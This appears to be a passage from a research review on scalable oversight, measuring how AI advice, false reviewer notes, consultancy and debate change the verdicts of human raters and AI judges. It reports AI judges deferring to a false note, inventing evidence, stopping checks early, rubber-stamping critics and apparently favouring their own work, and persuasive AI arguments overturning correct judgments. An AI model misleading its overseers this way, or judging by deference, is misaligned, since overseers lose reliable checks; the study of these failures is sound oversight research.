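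Research on complementarity usually compares the average performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as evaluators usually do.

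The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. In an experiment they cite, which used the same interface for several tasks, people scored 81% alone on bird photographs, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

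These averages don't show how many correct judgments people abandoned. The limits given earlier for separate groups allow for harmful flips in 0% to 10% of the bird cases and 0% to 31% of the hotel reviews. At 31%, people would have misjudged more than half of the reviews they could have judged correctly alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a larger analysis with the same limitation. It used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, with small checks by the researchers. Across 420 papers, people with AI help again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35).

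Explanations made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Neither analysis separates the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, although *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* found that explanations can help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong.

### Verdicts, reasoning and evidence

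Jain and colleagues did separate those cases. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7%, and individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority verdict of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Sending those 280 to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. (The researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.)

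The next experiment tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it was unsure of. This is a hard test because the AI was wrong on two in five of them. The experiment had ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two full write-ups supporting opposite verdicts, which amounts to a one-round debate.

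| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. This is probably because the write-up looks equally complete in both cases, so a rater who can't settle the question alone has little besides the argument itself to judge whether the answer is right. A rater given only quotations still has to work out what they imply, and may notice that they don't support the claim.

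The raters were in separate groups, so nobody observed an individual rater change a judgment. But if the groups were otherwise alike, the fall from 61.5% to about 45% means that the full write-up overturned at least a quarter of the correct judgments on sentences the AI got wrong.

An AI verdict seems to mislead raters most when it comes with reasoning or a confidence score. On the sentences the AI got wrong, accuracy fell detectably when raters saw a verdict with reasoning, and fell by a smaller but still detectable amount when they saw a verdict with a confidence score. With a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, any fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, and neither did the debate. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both, though the raters with only search results spent the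 longest on each sentence. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display.

If raters kept the accuracies in the table however often the AI was right, the full write-up would be the best option only when the AI was right on between about 74% and 76% of sentences. Below that range, raters would do better with search results and quotations. Above it, the AI would score higher without the raters. Raters would surely behave differently on easier sentences, so the exact thresholds mean little. But they illustrate a problem with the full write-up: an AI accurate enough to justify it may not need the rater, at least if average accuracy is all that matters.

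Search results and quotations caused no detectable harm, which is encouraging, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. Judging by the standard errors for the other displays, the margin of error on sentences the AI got wrong was about eight points either way, so this help could have reduced accuracy there by five points. The quotations may also have been good even when the AI's verdict was wrong. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the AI may have found the right source and misread it, in which case the rater saw good evidence without the misreading. The experiment therefore shows only that there was no detectable drop in accuracy when people saw the evidence this AI had selected, not that people resist misleading evidence.

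Neither warnings nor higher pay removed the harm from showing raters the full write-up. Raters saw warnings in several places on the screen that the output could mislead them. In a further test, the researchers doubled the pay of raters who got at least 80% right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

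### When the raters improve

The accuracy of the whole arrangement rose from 89.3% to 91.3% with search results, quotations, and a majority vote among several raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

The same pool of raters had improved with practice by a later wave. Working alone, they were right on 74.1% of judgments about the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference to their accuracy. The fullest display, which included the verdict and confidence score, lowered it to 70.0%.

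Raters with the full write-up were right about 70% of the time in both waves, even though their unaided accuracy rose by almost seven points between waves. The evaluators with the invented aid B in the first section showed a similar pattern. A company that tested the full write-up on its new raters and saw a small improvement would have had no reason to suspect that it would later make the same raters less accurate than they would be without it.

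### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Evidence protects people only if they look for signs that the AI is wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions with two possible answers each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, gave new probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave final probabilities. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

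Participants' average confidence in the AI's 12 wrong answers rose after the research, as it did for the right ones, even though the research should have exposed some of the errors. Over the whole process, participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. But many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and took that as confirmation. One felt they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

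It can be reasonable to become more confident after looking for a flaw and finding none. But an ideal reasoner's confidence in wrong answers should fall on average as evidence comes in, because evidence should contradict wrong answers more often than right ones. A rise suggests that participants searched in the wrong places or gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the AI. Recchia and colleagues call it confirmation bias. There were only 12 wrong answers, all in specialist fields, so the material participants could find on those questions may also have been unusually misleading.

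Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written for them to research when checking its answer. The list didn't help. Final accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it, while copying the AI's answers would have scored 75%. Experts later examined the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

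The longer version of the paper, by Recchia and colleagues, adds ten people who used the web but never saw an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The ten weren't part of the randomized comparison, so this is only a hint that the AI's answers kept some good researchers from scoring higher.

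Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Doing this can help the pair outscore either one alone even if nobody detects a mistake by examining the AI's argument, but it stops working once the AI knows everything the person does. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations anyway.

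### One side or both

If a single finished argument misleads people, an obvious remedy is to add an argument for the other side. In the before-and-after experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream views on COVID-19 gave up 36% of their correct judgments after hearing from a single consultant and 13% after a debate. The consultancy results can be broken down by whether the consultant was right and whether it contradicted the judge.

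| Outcome in consultancy | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when the consultant argued against it (yielding rate) | 60.5% of 76 | 39.1% of 64 |
| Gave up a right answer that the consultant supported | 8.8% of 68 | 11.9% of 67 |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the consultant argued for the right one | 77.5% of 40 | 72.1% of 43 |
| Harmful flip rate | 36% | 25% |

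Both groups accepted corrections at about the same rate, but the sceptics (people who doubted mainstream views on the disease) were much harder to talk out of a right answer. In consultancy, the sceptics' accuracy rose by five points, while the mainstream judges' accuracy fell by more than seven. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges and too small to distinguish from chance for sceptics. Each group had only 34 people, and a few very persuadable ones could account for much of the difference in how often the groups gave up right answers.

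Judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, which seems at odds with Rahman and colleagues' claim that a consultant's disagreement often triggered resistance. Judges who started out unsure were the most vulnerable to consultancy. Among those with 40% confidence or less in their first answer, 41% of right answers became wrong after consultancy and 12% after debate. Among the most confident, the figures were 27% and 13%.

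If mainstream judges had kept responding as the table describes, a consultant who was right about 74% of the time, instead of about half, would have brought their final accuracy to 71%, the same as debate. A consultant who was right more often than that would have beaten debate. But the 74% consultant would still have overturned about 22% of correct judgments, compared with 13% for debate.

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes close to testing this, with a chatbot whose initial answer was right on exactly three questions in four. All 192 participants could question the chatbot freely, and half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the chatbot initially got wrong, participants who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate. This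 comparison was unplanned, and each participant saw only one such question.

Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had initially got wrong, but they didn't always catch the mistake themselves. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These methods depend on the AI being inconsistent and would fail against an AI that is consistently wrong or hides its errors well.

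Presenting both sides therefore seems to protect people when the AI's answer is wrong, but it doesn't reliably make them more accurate overall. In the fact-checking experiment, the debate did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, but it lacked the full write-up's benefit when the AI was right. That debate was a single exchange of long texts by a model not trained to argue both sides, whereas the COVID-19 debates had three rounds and let judges ask questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which of these features matters.

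### Experts and planted errors

Most evaluators in these experiments were non-experts, but in *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to assess 12 teaching videos. An AI judge scored ten aspects of each video from 1 to 5 and gave reasons. The experts first scored everything without help, then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. To plant errors, the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable.

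On the scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. The AI contributed some real expertise. In a video on cell division, it pointed out that the narration places the copying of DNA at the wrong stage, an error all 12 experts had missed. But nobody scored the videos twice without AI help, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The reference scores also drew partly on the AI's comments, and when they were based only on the experts' own first ratings, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

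The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They spotted undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). For a randomly chosen planted error and a randomly chosen correct score, there is a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the error.

In Dong and colleagues' study, good advice moved the experts in 16% of ratings, and bad advice misled them in under 4%. They report a constructive-adoption rate of 16% and a misdirection rate of 17%, but the two rates have different denominators. The 16% is a share of all 960 ratings on correct AI scores, or about 154 ratings. Misdirection means moving towards a planted error and away from the reference score, and the 17% is a share of only the ratings that experts revised. Experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings on planted errors, or about 66, so roughly 11 of the 312 were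 misdirected.

These experts seem much harder to mislead than the fact-checkers or the COVID-19 judges, though their test was also easier in some respects. The researchers planted only errors that an expert could verify from the video, and the experts committed to a score before seeing the AI's. The experts also rarely changed their minds, revising only 17% of their ratings when the AI was right. The 4% counts even a small move on a five-point scale as misdirection, so it isn't a harmful flip rate and can't be compared with the other figures.

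### Critiques of code

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models, called critics, to find problems in code. The critics caught more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. According to OpenAI, a second reviewer preferred critiques written by a person and critic together to those written by an unaided person more than 60% of the time.

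In those experiments, people evidently filtered out some of the critic's false alarms. But preferences and bug counts don't measure how often a false alarm led someone to reject code they would otherwise have approved. To measure that, researchers would have to take sound code that reviewers accept when working alone and count how often reviewers reject it after reading a critique. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

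Automated review has since become part of ordinary software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a practical check on AI-written code now that people can't thoroughly review all of it. Developers often don't act on the comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments on GitHub led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. Comments attached to specific lines, and short ones with suggested code, led to changes more often than general remarks. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which examines 54,713 comments by three AI agents, cites an earlier finding that 60–70% of AI comments remain unresolved.

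Such figures make it unlikely that developers accept AI critiques wholesale, but they don't show that developers can tell good comments from bad ones.

AI help can slow reviewers down even when nobody accepts it. At Meta, one tool drafts a code change in response to a reviewer's comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial in late 2024 in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see these drafts, even if they neither accepted nor rejected them. Reviews slowed because reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. The slowdown disappeared after Meta collapsed the drafts on the reviewer's screen, so that they opened only with a click.

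## Are AI judges talked out of correct verdicts too?

AI judges can be talked out of correct verdicts too, even though, unlike human reviewers, they don't get tired, and many can check work directly by running code, querying a database or opening web pages. When Brown and colleagues gave four such judges a single false sentence from a supposed earlier reviewer, the judges abandoned between 11% and 38% of their correct verdicts.

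### One false note

The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge received the full record of what an AI agent had done, plus tools for inspecting the result, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five datasets covering database work, file organisation, web research, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and fixes for real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified). The datasets' automatic checks determined the correct verdicts.

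Each judge ran three times without the note and three times with it, and the majority verdict counted in each condition. Judges that had passed the work unaided read in the note that a domain expert had confidently found some requirements unmet, while judges that had failed it read that the expert had found them all met.

| Judge | Correct without the note | Harmful flips (share of correct verdicts) | Helpful flips (share of wrong verdicts) | Accuracy if the note contradicts only correct verdicts | Accuracy if it contradicts every verdict |
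|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 747 of 979 (76.3%) | 287 (38%) | 150 (65%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 731 of 978 (74.7%) | 78 (11%) | 81 (33%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 of 980 (72.1%) | 169 (24%) | 126 (46%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 of 980 (70.5%) | 196 (28%) | 120 (42%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues' headline figure is that the note overturns up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. That is the unweighted average of Opus 4.7's rates on the five datasets. Pooling all of its correct verdicts gives 38%. Rates for a single judge on a single dataset ranged from 3% (Sonnet on bug fixes, 10 of 393) to 77% (Qwen on database tasks, 36 of 47). Some of these flips may have had nothing to do with the note, because majority voting doesn't remove all run-to-run noise.

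Sonnet's results are a good argument for counting the two kinds of flip separately, because they can cancel out in the overall accuracy. The note changed 159 of Sonnet's 978 verdicts, but accuracy only rose from 74.7% to 75.1% because Sonnet abandoned 78 correct verdicts and corrected 81 wrong ones. On the database tasks, Sonnet changed 30 of its 82 verdicts, 15 in each direction, and its accuracy stayed at 70%.

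Sonnet's low harmful flip rate also depends heavily on the bug fixes, which make up about half of the cases. In the other cases, it abandoned 68 of 338 correct verdicts, or 20%. Sonnet had written the bug fixes and carried out the command-line tasks, and Brown and colleagues suspect it was biased toward approving its own work.

In ordinary use, an earlier reviewer would sometimes agree with the judge. Suppose that notes agreeing with the judge change nothing, and that the reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would then contradict 10% of the judge's correct verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones. Opus, the judge that bad notes harm most, would also gain the most from this reviewer. It would make about 29 harmful flips and 135 helpful ones, and its accuracy would rise to about 87%, while Sonnet's would rise to about 81%. Under these assumptions,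 the notes improve Opus's accuracy if the reviewer is right more than 66% of the time, and Sonnet's if the reviewer is right more than 49% of the time.

### Three ways to go wrong

Brown and colleagues compared each judge's runs with and without the note, and sorted the harmful flips into three types.

- **Over-trust.** The judge runs much the same checks, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. The judge that confirmed all 200 rows of a migrated database and failed the work anyway is an example.
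- **Hallucination.** The judge invents evidence or a requirement. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had sorted nine files correctly by size. It then failed the work on the theory that the agent had used a backup directory instead of the real one, although the backup directory was the one under review.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops checking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up a 12-row table and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note claiming that everything was done, it never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

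Over-trust accounted for 75% of the Opus judge's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. (The paper gives the Opus version as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) Under-investigation made up 11% for these two judges together, which leaves 14% to 22% for hallucination. The open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across these categories, and under-investigation made up 23% across all four judges. These percentages have a different denominator from the flip rates in the table because they are shares of individual runs, before any majority vote, on about 200 agent records. They also include ratings of qualities such as robustness as well as pass/fail verdicts.

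Three AI models voted on the type of each flip. To check their labels, three people independently labelled 97 flips in pass/fail verdicts. The human majority attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The AI models agreed with the human majority on 74% of the flips, but they chose hallucination 26 times and the human majority chose it nine times, so judges probably hallucinate less often than the AI labels suggest.

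If the judge already has the right evidence, telling it to investigate more may not help. The two Claude judges flipped more often in longer investigations (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the open-weight judges flipped less often in longer ones. But nobody assigned the judges to long or short investigations, and a judge may take more steps because the case is hard or because the note has already lowered its confidence in its answer.

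The wording of the note also matters. In a further test, Sonnet went through a fixed list of possible errors and marked the ones it found in failed work. After reading a note that the errors it had left unmarked were present, it marked 46% to 65% of them, depending on the phrasing. When the note was only a request to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. A claim from a domain expert had about twice the effect of the same claim from an earlier AI judge (80% against 38%), and "definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly".

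Even after a weak note, the four judges abandoned 8% of their correct verdicts, compared with 26% after the confident note. The weak note came from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought that the agent might not have finished.

### Rejecting good work and approving bad work

On four of the five datasets, the judges were easier to talk into failing good work than into passing bad work. The middle column below shows the share of rightly passed work that the judges were talked into failing, and the last column shows the share of rightly failed work that they were talked into passing.

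| Tasks | Correct approvals overturned | Correct rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Bug fixes | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues offer two possible reasons why bug fixes reverse the pattern. The judges may have seen this popular benchmark in training. The records also contain passing tests, and it may be harder to talk a judge out of a verdict supported by passing tests than one supported by weaker evidence. If so, tests offer little protection against the opposite error of accepting a bad fix, because an agent that wrote a bad fix usually had passing tests and believed it had succeeded.

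When the bug fixes are left out, all four judges abandoned a larger share of their correct approvals than of their correct rejections. Pooling all five datasets hides this pattern because there are so many bug fixes. In the pooled data, Qwen abandoned 23% of its correct approvals and 28% of its correct rejections, which makes it look slightly lenient. Without the bug fixes, the figures are 55% and 24%.

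### Telling the judge to ignore the note

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. The guard instruction is one line warning that any earlier verdict may be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion. The evidence checklist makes the judge cite something it observed for each requirement. For the learned skill, the researchers distilled the judge's past failures into a page of advice on checking work. The second pass reviews each "fail" verdict and overturns it if the judge cited no specific fault.

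| Remedy | Harmful flips, of correct verdicts | Helpful flips, of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The starting rates of 18% and 30% don't match the 11% and 33% that follow from Sonnet's counts of 78 and 81 flips. Averaging the five datasets equally gives 17% and 43%, which don't match the starting rates either. The rows can reasonably be compared with one another, but not with the earlier table.

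According to Brown and colleagues, the remedies that reduced harmful flips often reduced helpful flips by more. The guard instruction lowered the rate of harmful flips by 13 percentage points and the rate of helpful flips by 18. Relative to the starting rates, however, it removed 72% of the harmful flips and 60% of the helpful ones, so it was somewhat selective. The learned skill removed just over half of each, and the evidence checklist removed a far larger share of the helpful flips than of the harmful ones.

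Whether the guard instruction is worth using depends on how often the reviewer who writes the notes is right. Suppose a judge is right on 750 of 1,000 cases and the rates in the table hold. If the reviewer is right half the time, the instruction prevents about 49 harmful flips and loses about 23 corrections. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, it prevents about 10 flips and loses about 40 corrections. The two effects balance when the reviewer is right about 68% of the time.

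Some of the lost corrections had been right only by luck. When the AI models classified the helpful flips, they attributed 29% to simple deference, 38% to a new reading of evidence the judge already had and 33% to better investigation. In one case of better investigation, an agent claimed a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true, but when a note said the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list. An ideal remedy would keep corrections like this one. The guard instruction and the learned skill may also do worse in practice, because the researchers wrote them knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

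### Debate with AI judges, before 2026

The false note gave the judge only the reviewer's opinion, with no evidence. Debate and consultancy give the judge arguments, which can contain claims worth checking.

Early results with AI judges favored debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Much of the gain from debate could come from the debaters' quotations, which gave the judges their only access to the text.

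*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and judges of equal or lower ability decided. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate improved on no help for most judges when they couldn't see the source text, though they did better still when they could read it. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped one judge slightly, made no detectable difference to another, and reduced the accuracy of both the weakest judge and the one as capable as the debaters.

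Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to argue for. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice than in consultancy, but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. The models are now several generations old, but newer experiments show the same trade-off between the two kinds of error.

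### When both debaters are wrong

*Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) includes a direct count of changed verdicts. In the main version, two copies of a stronger model each wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged both. One, both or neither of the solutions could be right. The judge also saw the same two solutions without the arguments, which gave its unaided judgment for comparison.

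Consultancy, in which each model defended its own solution without replying to the other, changed 4.6% of the verdicts. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy. Debate therefore turned about 16% of all verdicts from right to wrong and corrected at most 5%, a net loss of about 11 percentage points. The harmful flip rate counts only verdicts that were right without the arguments, so it would be 20% if the judge had been right on 80% of the cases without them.

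The damage came mainly from judges approving wrong solutions. On programming tasks with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

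Both solutions were right in 82% of these programming rounds, so the 11% applies to fewer than one round in five. But oversight matters most in those rounds, because there is no good solution to approve.

Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong, so some of the "wrong" solutions that the judges approved may have been right. The original programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, had broken tests for 171 of its 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions for 208. Elasky and Nakasako used a repaired version, but in later work they stopped using BigCodeBench because of the quality of its labels.

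Other results were better for debate. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, the researchers generated four versions of each speech and used the one that scored highest. In the setup with one GPT-5-mini solution and a critic, this raised the judge's accuracy with debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only one of 16 comparisons that debate won; it lost 11 and tied four. On the hardest questions, the final answers were also right 18.4 points more often after debate than after consultancy, although the judge's verdicts on those answers were still less accurate after debate.

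### A critic that is free to agree

The same two researchers and a third obtained much better results with a different kind of debate in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both can then make further speeches before the judge decides whether the solution is right. The critic never has to attack a solution it agrees with.

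They measure performance by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right. The "answer only" column below shows the judge's unaided performance.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
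| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

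In the first three rows, judges were between 7.6 and 10.9 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In maths, part of debate's advantage comes from consultancy making judges less accurate. All three judges were worse at assessing solutions after reading the solver's defence of its own work than when they saw the solution alone. With the gpt-oss models, debate only brought the judge back to its accuracy when it saw the solution alone.

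One programming example shows a helpful flip. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the solution rejected only totals below *n*. The judge first approved it after running through the sample inputs. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case. The judge tried three points and a total of three, saw that the total must be at least five, and rejected the solution.

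In another example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection, citing a special case for zero that didn't exist in the code. Elasky and colleagues found that this judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked solutions less when a critic was present. It had done its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 31% with debate. The judges that gained most from debate did their own checking in over 90% of such cases.

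They conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on the code tasks with a model as large as the critic, the judge's score when it saw only the answer rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score with debate hardly changed. The better judge needed less help, so most of debate's advantage disappeared.

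These scores don't show how many correct verdicts the judges abandoned, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a partial answer by reporting how approval rates changed when judges saw the critic's opening statement. The Opus 4.5 judge's approval rate rose by 33.3 percentage points for right solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. Opus 4.6 solved about 72 of the 119 puzzles, so the judge approved a net total of about 24 more right solutions and four more wrong ones. It must therefore have made at least four harmful flips, even in one of debate's best results. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code, approval of wrong solutions fell by 35 points and approval of right ones rose by 1.8. These are also net changes, so either could include harmful flips.

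The judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Cases that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, so bad advice probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, despite instructions to check for themselves.

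More argument can make an AI judge's verdicts worse. The researchers examined cases in which a judge accepted a solution after the critic's opening statement but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters thought it was correct. In these cases, the judge tended to make up its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Instructions in the prompt to be sceptical seemed to encourage this, and removing them improved the judge's verdicts when it heard from only one side.

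A commenter on the post objected that this wasn't really debate, because nobody had to argue against the solution, and that the adversarial case is what matters for scalable oversight. The researchers accepted that their debates were collaborative. The critic's errors were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions, rather than false objections. A critic rewarded for getting solutions rejected might behave very differently.

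### Does the protocol favour honest AIs?

Flip counts depend on how the AI behaves during the test. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of how the AI would fare if it behaved differently. They run each question twice, once with an AI that argues for the true answer and once with an AI that argues for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

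ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that. The two needn't add up to one, because they come from separate runs. If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the liar with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. At zero, an AI does equally well by lying.

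Their example of why this matters is a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. Suppose the AI is right on 95 of 100 questions, and the judge alone is right on 80. If the AI's five errors are spread evenly across the questions, believing the AI raises the judge's accuracy to 95% and causes only four harmful flips, a rate of 5%. The protocol scores very well on both measures but provides no oversight, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily. Its ASD is therefore zero.

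In a small test, Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing. They replaced the logarithms with a related score, and by their formula the ASD is then twice the difference between *p*(true) and *p*(false). The results are given here as differences in probability, which are easier to read. With no help, the judge gave the true answer about 62 points more probability than the false one. With debate, the gap was 68 to 71 points, depending on the format. With a single written argument, honest AIs had an advantage of about 61 points. With consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, the advantage was only 14 to 18 points, so asking questions apparently made this judge easier to mislead.

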